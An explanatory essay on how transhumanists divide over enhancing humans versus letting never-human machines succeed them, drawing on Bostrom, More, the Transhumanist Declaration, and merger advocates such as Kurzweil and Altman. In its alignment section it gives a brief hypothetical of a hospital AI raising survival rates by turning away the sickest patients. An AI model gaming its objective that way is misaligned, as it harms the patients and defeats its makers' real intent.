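# The transhumanist division over human enhancement and replacement by machines

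## What transhumanism is and the futures it imagines

Transhumanism is a movement in favour of using technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and bounded intelligence. Transhumanists agree that present-day humanity need not be the last stage of intelligent life, but they disagree about who should come next. In one future they discuss, some people alive today live for centuries, and their memory and understanding grow until no present-day human could follow their thoughts. In another, civilisation consists of machines more intelligent than those enhanced people and includes no former humans. Some transhumanists want the first future and dread the second, while others would be content with the second.

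The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) defines transhumanism as the movement that holds it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through applied reason. The chief means are technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Bostrom wants these technologies to be widely available but voluntary, and he hopes for a world in which some people choose to stay as they are and others respect that choice. His *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in 1957 for a more modest idea, "man remaining man, but transcending himself", though the later movement dropped the condition that man remain man.

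Max More, the British-born philosopher who gave "transhumanism" its modern sense, had a different emphasis. His *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats his 1990 definition, which says that transhumanists seek to continue and accelerate "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". Taken literally, this leaves room for a machine civilisation, since a machine that was never human could still be intelligent life. But the wording shouldn't be given too much weight, because More goes on to explain that "we" can become posthuman by applying technology to ourselves. *Transhumanism*, by Multicore and Kaj_Sotala on the wiki of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, gives a narrower definition that excludes the machine civilisation, describing the movement as favouring human enhancement. Still, people with opposite views on whether machines should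 succeed humans could all accept More's definition.

### The basic terms

Human enhancement means changing existing or future people to increase their capacities. Mild forms are familiar. The website *What is Transhumanism?*, which carries a later version of the FAQ, lists coffee, exercise and study skills among the enhancements already in common use. A drug that sharpened a healthy person's memory would be a stronger form, and a therapy that halted ageing would be much stronger still. Bostrom argues that the transhumanist programme depends on nothing more exotic than memory drugs, genetic engineering, anti-ageing medicine and closer links between people and computers. In 2005 he thought all of these either already existed or were a few decades away.

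A posthuman is a being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of any present human that it is no longer clearly human by today's standards. The woman who lives for centuries would probably qualify. Bostrom thinks that anyone who stayed healthy and lived indefinitely would become posthuman, provided they kept accumulating memories, skills and intelligence. But he also counts completely synthetic AIs as possible posthumans, along with improved copies of human minds in computers and biological people with a great many augmentations. More describes becoming posthuman as an escape from disease, ageing and inevitable death, which fits a person better than a machine that never aged. Hoping for a posthuman future therefore leaves open whether people now alive will have a part in it. Bostrom also makes clear that the word does not imply that humans have died out.

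Uploading is the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. Technicians first scan a particular brain in great detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and imaging the slices with microscopes. From the scan they reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. Then they run the resulting model on a powerful computer. A wiring diagram alone would probably not be enough, because the strength of each connection and its stability over time also matter. If the procedure worked, someone with the original's memories and personality would exist as software and could live in a robot body or a virtual world.

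In a more gradual version, surgeons replace neurons with artificial parts one at a time until the whole cortex is artificial. More thinks the same mind might persist through this. His answer rests on functionalism, which most transhumanists accept. On this view, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between sensations, other mental states and behaviour, so silicon could play that role as easily as tissue. Transhumanists differ on the further question of whether the original person survives. Bostrom reports a widely accepted view that you survive if your memories, values and dispositions carry over and your earlier stages help to cause your later ones. Two copies of one upload would meet these conditions equally well, and he leaves open which of them would be you, or married to your spouse.

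Merger would leave the brain in place and join it to AI systems so closely that the two work as one mind. For example, a doctor's implant might supply a rare diagnosis as directly as her own memory does. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) presented interfaces between chips and neurons as a less extreme way to fuse minds with computers than uploading. The implant he described would let its owner "plug in" to cyberspace, but it would not make the brain and computer a single mind.

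A superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people at nearly everything a mind can do, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with others. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else therefore doesn't qualify. Bostrom distinguishes a weak form, such as a human mind running a thousand times faster, from a strong form that is also better in kind, since no amount of speeding up would give a dog's brain the equivalent of a human intellect. Engineers might create a superintelligence by copying the brain's learning rules, by using methods that produce something that doesn't closely resemble a human mind, or by uploading a person and then improving the upload. "Many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves," he writes, though he calls this a long-term and uncertain goal.

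Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, would want it to pursue. For example, a hospital might have an AI system raise its survival rate, and the system might do so by turning away the sickest patients, which nobody wanted. In 2003, Bostrom insisted on "human-friendly values" because a superintelligence indifferent to human welfare could cause human extinction. He also worried that the first superintelligence might serve only one person or a small group. Its makers would then get what they wanted but most of humanity would not, so the definition covers two different aims.

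### Posthumanism in the universities

Scholars in the humanities also use the word "posthuman", usually in a different sense. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) describes a group of academic posthumanisms that grew out of criticism of humanism, including Rosi Braidotti's vitalist materialism and ethnographies that follow several species at once. One criticism is that Europeans who spoke of universal humanity excluded women, enslaved Africans and colonised peoples from it, and used the idea to justify excluding them. Another is that humanists set human beings apart from the rest of nature, with ruinous results for nature. Posthumanists respond by treating people as one part of a web of forces and relations beyond their control, a view that requires no implants or uploading.

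In the FAQ, Bostrom calls it "a confusion or corruption" of the term to write as though people could become posthuman by changing how they think of themselves. He holds that it takes radical technological changes to brains and bodies. Academic posthumanists, Farman reports, regard transhumanism as an intensified form of the old humanism because it seeks to enhance the rational, self-directing individual, whom they think humanism already exalts too much. Both camps agree that human nature is neither fixed nor sacred. But academic posthumanists mainly argue about how to understand the people who exist now, while transhumanists mainly argue about which beings should exist later. Only the second argument bears on whether machines should succeed humanity.

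### The organisations

The modern movement began in 1988, when More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. They meant the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and presents extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking. Bostrom writes that the pair founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More dates the institute's email list to 1991, so either one date is slightly off or the list came before the formal organisation.

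The list probably mattered more than the institute's conferences. Many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and its regulars included Robin Hanson, later an economist, and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. Its politics leaned libertarian, and "spontaneous order" was one of the Extropian principles until More replaced it with "open society".

Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association early in 1998. They wanted a common organisation for transhumanists of all political views, and a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. The association had to accommodate a wide range of aims, including Pearce's own programme of abolishing suffering in humans and other animals, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering.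 Its founding documents were a short Declaration and the first version of the FAQ, to which More contributed, as the association's circle overlapped with that of his Extropy Institute. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and in 2008 the association took the name Humanity+, under which it became the movement's central organisation.

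### From enhancement to replacement

The futures these people discussed can be roughly ordered by how much of a present-day person would be left at the end. The table shows what would happen to the woman from the opening example in each one.

| Future | What happens to her |
|---|---|
| Mild enhancement | She keeps her body and brain, with better health and a sharper memory |
| Radical enhancement | She stops ageing, and repeated changes to her body and brain take her beyond any present human |
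| Merger | Her brain remains, but AI does part of her thinking |
| Uploading | No living tissue remains; her memories and character run on a computer |
| Coexistence with synthetic minds | She may live on in any of these forms, beside machines that were never human |
| Replacement | Machines that were never human hold humanity's place, and she and her kind are gone or no longer count |

Machines might replace humans by killing everyone, or without a war, as people had fewer and fewer children while machines took over the work and then the government. Coexistence need not lead to replacement, since new kinds of minds can be created while humans continue to exist.

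The order is a simplification, because the routes can cross. Someone might upload first and then add so many new faculties that little of their original character remained, leaving them further from their starting point than someone with a merged brain. Bostrom's 1998 essay covers most of the range in no particular order, from personality pills and vastly extended lives to uploading and superintelligent machines. It also has an entry for the "extinction of intelligent life", but none for a future in which humans vanish and their machines flourish. Intelligent life would survive in that future, which is the one transhumanists came to quarrel over.

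Transhumanists disagree little about the early stages. According to More, transhumanists of all kinds support people's freedom to use anti-ageing treatments, drugs that improve thinking or mood, and cryonics, the freezing of the legally dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They do disagree about uploading, but mostly about whether it is possible and whether the person would survive it. Someone who refuses to upload because she expects the copy to be a stranger has the same aim as an enthusiast for uploading, which is to survive.

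The disagreement about succession concerns futures in which no existing person survives, even in altered form. It does not match the distinction Farman mentions between carbon-based transhumanism, which aims at better bodies, and silicon-based transhumanism, which is interested in uploaded minds and superintelligence. Many who want to be uploaded see it as a way of staying alive, while an engineered biological species could be entirely carbon-based and include no former humans. Farman's broader summary, in which transhumanists expect conscious machines to make "fleshy humans" obsolete, fits one wing of the movement but misdescribes those who want the machines' powers for people.

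The other candidate is moral status, on which the two sides are closer than one might expect. More explains that transhumanists typically judge a being by its sapience, sentience and personhood, and give similar standing to humans, animals, cyborgs and machine intelligences that have these to a similar degree. An opponent of replacement can accept all of that and agree that a conscious machine has rights, but she denies that its existence makes up for the loss of the people it replaced. The roboticist Hans Moravec, by contrast, welcomed machines as humanity's heirs. In the 2020s, the view that such a succession would be good, or at least acceptable, came to be called successionism.

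Bostrom sided with the opponents early. In a September 2001 postscript to his 1998 essay, he conceded that the public's fear of transhumanism was partly legitimate, since people pursuing technological improvements could lose some of what they value most. He wrote that transhumanists should strive for "not technology instead of humanity, but technology for humanity".

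## Where transhumanist organisations drew the line

Bostrom spoke only for himself in that postscript, so the documents that transhumanists published jointly are a better guide to what the movement had agreed on. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the first FAQ, and Bostrom describes both it and the Declaration as attempts at consensus. The passages relevant to succession concern whose potential technology should broaden, whose well-being counts, and what might go badly wrong.

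### The Extropian Principles

More wrote the Extropian Principles and kept revising them. In the August 1992 version, reproduced in a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he wanted "an unlimited lifespan" and even "infinite existence". By 1998 the lifespan was "indefinite", and in the 2003 version, which More treats as still current, it is "open-ended". The promise became more modest, but it was always made to individuals, who would not benefit from it if machines replaced them.

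In January 1996 More also described how people would become posthumans, whom he defined as persons of unprecedented capacity. They would first absorb the principles and become "transhuman", then rebuild their bodies and brains once technology allowed it. Every posthuman would therefore have started as a human being. More expected people to finish by "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis".

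In version 3.0, from 1998, he changed that phrase to "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves". When two things merge, it is unclear which will dominate, whereas a person who integrates a device into herself is still in charge. The change may have been only stylistic, because More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, told readers of the first draft that he wanted a more sober tone.

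Other changes in version 3.0 went the opposite way. More dropped the definition of posthumans as people who had transformed themselves, and he added a sentence calling humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". Someone who hoped for a machine civilisation could quote that sentence with approval, but the next is less helpful to them because it advocates using science to speed up "our move" to a transhuman or posthuman condition. Both versions include Moravec's *Mind Children* among the first ten books to read, with a warning that listing a book doesn't imply full agreement with it.

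More lists artificial intelligence, along with genetic engineering and virtual reality, among the things that will speed up people's transformation. In 1998 he adds that technology is a means to better lives and that its designers should make it suit its users. He never treats machines as beings with interests.

He also says little about risk. In 1996 he attacked "apocalyptic environmentalism" for its doomsday predictions. He removed the attack in 1998, but he did not mention human extinction in either version. In both he favours developing powerful technologies carefully, then says in the same sentence that Extropians will not "cringe before the unfamiliar".

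More's Principles protect people by rejecting coercion, even when its defenders appeal to the good of the whole. Nobody could therefore rightly force humans to make way for better minds, though people could choose to make way.

### The word "posthuman" in the FAQ

The World Transhumanist Association began its own documents in 1998. On 8 April, in an email titled *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) announced the first Declaration as a version that "will have to do for now" and asked how other people explained transhumanism in one sentence. Sandberg explained it as the idea that rational means can improve the human condition beyond its current stage. Bostrom settled on the idea that technology will transform the human condition dramatically, and that it is good to use rational methods to overcome "our biological limitations". Human extinction would fit the first part of Bostrom's definition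 but not the second, because dying out does not overcome a limitation.

The draft *FAQ* that Bostrom (1998) circulated in July was less clear about who would benefit. He defined a posthuman as "a human successor" so transformed and augmented that it is no longer merely human, then allowed posthumans to be "completely synthetic" in the next sentence. The two sentences are consistent if "synthetic" describes what a being is made of. A woman whose body parts had all been replaced would be completely synthetic but would have started out human, and in the same draft Bostrom foresaw synthetic parts and computers gradually replacing human bodies. But if "synthetic" means built from scratch, no human has been transformed, and the machine is a successor only in the sense that it came afterwards.

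Uploading could count as either enhancement or replacement. In another draft that August, Bostrom (1998) wrote that people who think they are essentially information, rather than "the grey, cheesy lump inside your skull", might view uploading as preserving their identity. Anyone who thinks otherwise would regard the upload as another new being.

By 2003, "synthetic" could no longer be read as referring only to materials, because Bostrom's published FAQ lists completely synthetic AIs and enhanced uploads as separate kinds of posthuman. The synthetic ones therefore can't simply be former humans in a new medium. Bostrom also removed the word "successor" from the definition. Whether or not he meant to, he made it easier for a machine that was never human to count as posthuman. Version 3.0 of the FAQ, on the website *What is Transhumanism?*, repeats the passage.

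Bostrom doesn't use this wide sense consistently. Elsewhere in the 2003 text he asks whether "posthumans or superintelligent machines" will endanger other people, as though the machines were not posthumans, and he writes of human beings "developing into posthuman persons".

### The FAQ on replacing people

The FAQ is much clearer about what transhumanists are aiming at. In it, Bostrom writes that the human condition has improved if the conditions of individual humans have improved. He holds that competent adults are usually the best judges of their own good, so an improvement gives them more opportunity to shape their lives according to their informed wishes. A world with better minds but no humans would not be an improvement by this standard, because there would be no humans whose conditions could have improved.

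He concludes that people "are not disposable" and that it would be wrong to let existing people die unnecessarily in order to replace them with better ones. He says the transhumanist goal is to give everyone alive today or born later the option of becoming posthuman, "not to replace existing humans with a new breed of super-beings".

The same premise leads Bostrom to want development at maximal speed "in at least some fields". About 150,000 people die every day, so he argues that each week's delay in extending life means a million more deaths. The qualification leaves room for slower development in other fields, which he needs because he also thinks a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone whom life-extending medicine was meant to save.

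On the same page of the FAQ, Bostrom rejects speciesism, the view that a being's moral status depends heavily on its biological species. This is consistent with his opposition to replacing humans, because he objects on behalf of the individuals who would die and makes no appeal to the species. On his reasoning, it would also be wrong to delete a conscious machine to make room for a cleverer one. He does leave some room for people to favour their own kind, since he includes belonging to the same community as whoever is making the judgement, with a "perhaps even", among the things that may help to determine moral status.

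### People who stay as they are

Someone who refuses all enhancement might accept Bostrom's goal but still fear those who become posthuman. The FAQ addresses this fear in its answer on whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten people who aren't augmented.

Bostrom grants that any society runs some risk that one group will decide another is fit for slavery or slaughter. Modern societies guard against this with laws and institutions, which work even though citizens differ widely in strength, health and talent. Adding some technologically enhanced people needn't make them fail. He also doubts that enhancement would split humanity into two hostile species, because people would probably modify themselves in many ways and to many degrees, so the enhanced and the unenhanced would overlap. He compares this to height, where the tallest 90% of the population could in principle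 get together and kill or enslave the shortest 10% but don't.

The comparison is reasonable for moderate enhancement. Tall people depend on short ones as colleagues, customers and relatives, and the police can arrest tall people too. It is much less reassuring about a being that could defeat everyone else at once, and Bostrom doesn't apply it to that case. For a single being or small group capable of taking over the planet, he stops relying on institutions and says the builders must make sure that what they create has "humane inclinations". He says a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and before running it, its builders should have to make a strong case that launching it is safer than the alternatives. For this he cites *Creating Friendly AI* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety who also helped to edit version 2.0 of the FAQ.

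A machine that met these conditions would be unlikely to replace humanity, at least against humanity's wishes. The FAQ doesn't explain how anyone could give a machine such a goal or check that the machine had it.

Bostrom is also more worried about catastrophe than More was in either version of the Principles. He thinks it would be unduly optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster before people can become posthuman at less than 20%, though he admits that any such figure is partly subjective. He would count it as an existential disaster if the first superintelligence served only a few people, even if intelligent life survived and did well, because at most a tiny fraction of humans would enjoy the benefits of posthumanity. This reasoning suggests that he would not be satisfied by a civilisation of machines in which no humans enjoyed those benefits.

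### The Declaration in 2002 and 2009

The World Transhumanist Association's *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002), in R. Gauthier's French translation, commits transhumanists to the well-being of everything that has feelings, whether these arise in a human, artificial, posthuman or animal brain. It lists posthuman and artificial brains separately, so it doesn't use "posthuman" in the FAQ's wide sense. The Declaration also goes well beyond the Extropian Principles, which treated machines as merely useful.

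Baily, Sandberg and colleagues wrote the original *Transhumanist Declaration* in 1998. Various authors and organisations modified it before the Humanity+ board adopted the current eight clauses in March 2009. The clause on well-being now covers humans, non-human animals and "any future artificial intellects, modified life forms, or other intelligences" that science may produce. It no longer lists posthumans, and the word "posthuman" appears nowhere in the 2009 text. Perhaps the drafters thought that "modified life forms" covered them. The omission avoids the question of whether a posthuman must once have been human.

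The Transhumanist Declaration uses narrower language about potential. Clause 1 expresses the hope of broadening "human potential" by overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. Clause 2 concerns humanity's unrealised potential and "enhanced human conditions". Clause 8 lists techniques that people might choose for themselves, from memory aids to cryonics. The 2002 version has a very similar clause.

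A conscious machine is therefore entitled to consideration under clause 7, but clauses 1 and 2 do not obviously cover it. An opponent of replacement could reasonably conclude that transhumanism is a human project that includes a promise to treat other minds well. A supporter would have to argue that humanity's potential includes whatever its machines do after humans are gone. That reading stretches the wording, although no clause rules it out.

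The 2009 text treats risk far more seriously than either version of the Extropian Principles. In clause 3 the drafters warn of realistic scenarios, some drastic and some subtle, in which people lose most or all "of what we hold valuable", and add that "not all change is progress". In clause 5 they call for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, defined in the FAQ as events that would end intelligent life or cripple its potential for good. But they name no particular disaster and do not mention human extinction. What counts as a loss depends on what the reader holds valuable. Someone who cares most about her grandchildren would see a machine civilisation without them as a total loss, while someone who cares about knowledge and happiness wherever they occur might think little of value had been lost.

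The Declaration's general wording has helped it spread. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* calls it the closest thing the movement has to a shared creed. The association has affirmed the Declaration since 2006. It finds an echo of the hope of resurrection in the clause on ageing, and it sees Joseph Smith's teaching that animals have spirits as support for the clause on all sentience. Since a text written mostly by secular people serves these believers well, it can probably also serve people who disagree about machines.

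### A later manifesto

Humanity+ also publishes a more personal statement, *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, by the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More (1983). She first set out her position in a few lines of verse. In the fourth version, from 2020, she imagines AI as part of a person, in the form of a "Metabrain", a prosthesis attached to the cortex and limbic system that would help a faltering brain, store memories and add to its owner's intelligence. The only danger from AI she names is to privacy, as AI was already used in medicine and in databases for research on ageing.

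Her use of terms differs from Bostrom's. She describes the transhuman as a transformation of the human species that continues to evolve with technology, and she wants to be transhuman herself. The posthuman, she writes, began in science fiction and now has more to do with artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and uploads. She denies that humans are the final stage, but the stages she has in mind belong to "our species". She also rejects the charge that transhumanists favour humans over other forms of life. Like the 2009 Declaration, her manifesto therefore combines hopes for human beings with moral concern for everyone else. She doesn't discuss what should happen if machines can operate without the people they were built to assist.

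### Whether the texts exclude replacement

Whether these documents give grounds for condemning replacement by machines depends on how it happens. All of them do if machines kill people who want to go on living, or take over the resources those people need. The Principles forbid coercion, the Declaration commits its supporters to human well-being and individual autonomy, and the FAQ explicitly rejects replacing existing people.

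Now suppose that nobody dies early. Over three centuries people have fewer and fewer children because they prefer other ways of living, and the last human dies old and content among flourishing conscious machines. Nobody is coerced, so the Extropian Principles give no reason to object, and More's remark about a transitory stage might even suggest welcoming this outcome. The 2009 Declaration offers little more basis for objecting. Clause 6 recognises responsibilities towards generations that will exist, but it doesn't oblige anyone to bring them into existence, and clause 7 would apply to the machines.

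The FAQ comes closest to excluding this outcome. Its stated goal is to give human beings the option of becoming posthuman, which is impossible once no human beings remain. But Bostrom argues for that goal on the grounds that existing people are not disposable, and in this case nobody has disposed of them. He could object that much of humanity's potential had gone unrealised. A defender could reply that the machines are posthuman by Bostrom's own definition.

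A transhumanist who would be content for machines to succeed humanity could therefore endorse the 2009 Declaration in good faith, as long as the succession was peaceful. She could also accept nearly all of the 2003 FAQ, including its definition of a posthuman, but not its statement of what transhumanists are trying to achieve.

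## The case for people becoming posthuman themselves

The FAQ's promise to give everyone the option of becoming posthuman matters only if becoming posthuman would be worthwhile. Chimpanzees cannot understand human philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships, and Bostrom (2003) suggests in *Transhumanist Values* that people are just as poorly equipped to imagine what living a radically enhanced life would be like. Some of the ways of living beyond people's reach may be extremely valuable, so he makes the opportunity to explore them the core transhumanist value.

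Bostrom argues that posthuman goods could be values even for people who can't understand them now. He uses a theory of the philosopher David Lewis, on which your values are the things you would want to desire if you knew them perfectly and thought about them as clearly as possible. For example, if a man who has never heard a string quartet would want to be someone who loves the music if he knew it well, then quartets are already a value for him. Bostrom concludes that transhumanists don't have to favour posthumans over humans. They favour humans by helping them realise their ideals, some of which may be out of reach for a human brain and body.

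### Health, cognition and emotion

Bostrom (2008) makes the argument in more detail in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. He discusses three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as musical understanding and a sense of humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people. One posthuman capacity is enough, so a woman who stayed vigorous for three centuries would be posthuman even if her cognition and emotion never improved. Like the FAQ's definition, this one allows for machines that were never human, although an abstract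 of the 2013 reprint narrows it to "a human being".

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman. He does not address whether this is feasible, what it would cost or how it would affect society. He grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

For healthspan, he relies mainly on how people behave. They install airbags in their cars, and employers have to pay more for dangerous work. Their stated preferences are less consistent. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% later said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He gives more weight to people who are already old, since they are better placed to judge what another year is worth. Among 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any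 time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. This is good evidence that people of 90 usually want to reach 91, but much weaker evidence that anyone would want to reach 900. Nobody would have to live that long, though, because a person with the capacity to live for centuries could stop using it.

The argument about cognition is weaker. Bostrom thinks that gifted people are at least as eager to improve as everyone else. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but skilled musicians do not seem to care less about having a better ear than unskilled ones do. He argues that if every gain within the human range is worth having, it would be strange for further gains to become worthless exactly where that range ends. But he admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and he notes another possible explanation, which is that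 some people may have become skilled musicians because they already cared unusually strongly about music.

Emotional enhancement is the hardest to define, because people disagree about which kinds of character are admirable. Bostrom compares present-day adults to children who can't see why grown-ups care so much about romantic love. There may be feelings that no human brain can produce but that people would treasure if they had them, though his argument doesn't depend on such feelings existing.

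He also argues that posthumans could live far more kinds of life than humans can, so it would be surprising if all the best ones were open to humans. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley and hears from a sage about the plains, lakes and forests beyond the ridge. Presumably the larger territory also contains places much worse than the valley, so the analogy gives reason both to explore and to care about who decides where to settle.

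### Why becoming posthuman differs from being replaced

A life can be good even if you wouldn't benefit from acquiring it. Bostrom supposes that Joseph Haydn had a better life than a certain Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. But Bloggs wouldn't necessarily gain by turning into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and the resulting person would probably not be Bloggs.

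A person who became posthuman could gain new abilities and still keep her memories, projects and friends. Bostrom thinks the case for her survival is strongest when the changes add capacities without removing any, when they come gradually, and when she freely and competently chooses each step. It also helps if she can still use her old abilities and can fit the change into the story of her life. Growing up is a comparably large change, and nobody considers it a misfortune for the child.

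Someone who would survive becoming posthuman may still have reasons to refuse. If Bloggs is devoted to his wife, and she wants above all that he not become posthuman, the change might be bad for him overall. Bostrom accepts this, which is why he speaks of most people and not everyone. He disputes the objection that each kind of creature flourishes in its own way, so that a human has no more to gain from becoming posthuman than a clover has from becoming a rhododendron. He replies that a clover has interests only metaphorically, whereas a person can actually take an interest in being something else.

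When Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman would be good for someone, he means good for the person who changes, so none of this supports replacing people with machines. A 90-year-old who wants another year wants to live it herself, and replacing her with a machine wouldn't give her that. If machines replaced Bloggs, he would be even worse off than if he turned into Haydn, because he wouldn't be the one living any better life that followed.

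*Transhumanist Values* describes a starker case in which all six billion people then alive die instantly and painlessly and are replaced by six billion very similar people. Bostrom holds that we should strongly resist this, because the newcomers would not make six billion involuntary deaths acceptable. Since the newcomers are so similar to the people they replace, his objection doesn't depend on their being inferior, and making them superior wouldn't answer it.

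A supporter of replacement could still use part of the argument. If some posthuman lives would be very good, perhaps the world would be better for containing them, whoever lived them. In the 2008 essay Bostrom avoids that question by considering only how good a life is for the person living it. But in 2003 he allowed that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if they would have more worthwhile lives than the humans who would otherwise exist, and noted that this reason doesn't require us to become posthuman ourselves. It has some force in a peaceful succession, where no one dies early and the only question is who comes next, but it doesn't justify killing anyone.

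### The right to change and the right to refuse

Bostrom adds a historical warning to the FAQ's case for letting individuals choose their own enhancements: eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism both involved central plans for better people, and both went badly. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) reports that transhumanists would normally let parents choose enhancements for their children as well. A child cannot consent before birth.

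Transhumanists call the right to alter one's own body morphological freedom. Max More uses the phrase for the freedom of physical form that posthumans would enjoy, but Sandberg argues in *Morphological Freedom* (2013), which began as a 2001 talk, that people already have this right. He reasons that the right to life is worth little without the freedom to act on one's own behalf, and that people can't act freely while someone else controls their bodies. He adds that if people may pursue happiness as they understand it, they must be free to change their bodies when their happiness depends on it, whether that means dyeing their hair or changing sex.

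This is a negative right, so others may not stop Sandberg from turning his skin green, but they need not help him or pay for it. The same right protects people who want to stay as they are. Sandberg imagines officials in a national health service who notice that curing disabled people would save money. Many disabled people would welcome a cure, but others have made the disability part of who they are. He argues that a ban on compulsory treatment would not protect this second group enough, because officials could still denounce them as irresponsible and a waste of public resources. People who refuse a cure would also need laws against discrimination and a public that tolerates unusual bodies.

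Sandberg's right obliges nobody to help, so it will not bring enhancements to the poor. The FAQ goes further, with the goal of giving everyone the option. Bostrom's reasons for wide access are partly generous, such as fairness and the relief of suffering, and partly selfish, since wide access would also improve your own chances of being included.

### Merger as a way to survive

Bostrom's argument is about what people would gain. Some advocates of merger add that people who stay as they are may not last long beside machines that surpass them.

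The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google, is the most optimistic of them. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he regards AI as an extension of human minds, much as a stick extended the reach of the first hominid to pick one up, and denies that it is an "alien invasion" with which people will have to compete for survival. He expects AI to pass human intelligence by 2029. He predicts that in the late 2030s robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through the capillaries and connect its top layer wirelessly to artificial neurons in the cloud, and that by 2045 people will be a million times more intelligent.

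The stick is a poor comparison because an advanced AI, unlike a stick, might have aims of its own. Kurzweil's dates also leave nearly a decade in which machines are cleverer than people but have not yet merged with them. Even if merger would keep people safe, they would need some other protection until then.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the defensive argument more directly in 2017. Altman, in *The Merge*, predicts that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. He reasons that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have, and here the prize is to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". If humans and AI merged, they would be on one team whose members cared about each other. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he describes is that humans serve as the "biological bootloader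 for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.)

This argument only works if the AI wants dominance. In his FAQ, Bostrom told builders to prevent that by making a superintelligence friendly, and if they succeeded, there would be no contest to escape. The argument also requires that merger leave no rivals, but merging some people with some AI systems wouldn't stop anyone from running other AI systems separately. Altman suggests that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or, in its mildest form, just close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that a friendship isn't a merger. The objection is sound, because two friends can still want something that only one of them can have.

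Elon Musk has given a similar reason for Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded in 2016. He has said that even a benign superintelligence would leave people behind unless they had a fast enough connection to computers to keep up. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, reports in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, 2026) that Musk expects biological intelligence soon to make up less than 1% of all intelligence on Earth. If he is right, someone who wanted to keep up would have to do nearly all her thinking outside her skull, and it is disputed whether the result would still be her. *Humanity's Next Leap* claims more modestly that people will need some fusion with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world.

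### Tools or successors

By 2026 Altman had a financial as well as a philosophical interest in people merging with machines. According to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), OpenAI led an investment that January in Merge Labs, his own company for connecting brains to computers. The essay treats his talk of the merge as a pitch to investors presented as a prediction. On 1 May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them".

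Torres does not find this reassuring. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading people's brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. He had also signed up with a company called Nectome, hoping to have his brain uploaded after death. Torres distinguishes devices that help humans as humans, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from technologies that would turn people into a new digital species. On this view, regardless of what Altman now says about augmentation, his merge would end humanity in its present form.

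The post and the 2017 essay are easier to reconcile than Torres suggests. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman dice che OpenAI non vuole sostituirci con l'AI* shows that the post was about jobs. Altman thought alarming forecasts about employment were probably exaggerated in the long run, and expected new and perhaps more satisfying occupations to appear. Even in 2017, he presented the merge as a way for people to avoid fading out. The charge of replacement holds only if a person who transforms herself has been replaced, and Bostrom's comparison with growing up gives some reason to doubt that.

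A more awkward inconsistency is that Altman described AI as a rival species in 2017 but as a set of tools in 2026. If AI is a set of tools, people don't need to merge with it to survive. By September 2026 he was relying on other protections. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that AI "must always serve people". He called it unacceptable for humanity to lose control of the future to AI, and proposed alignment research, monitoring and independent auditors as remedies.

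### Unequal access

Torres asks who would own the computers that run digital minds, and predicts that the rich would never let the masses join them there. The evidence is mostly that technology billionaires live in gated communities and buy bunkers, which shows that they like seclusion but not that they would exclude people who could pay. The milder worry that the rich might become digital minds first is harder to dismiss.

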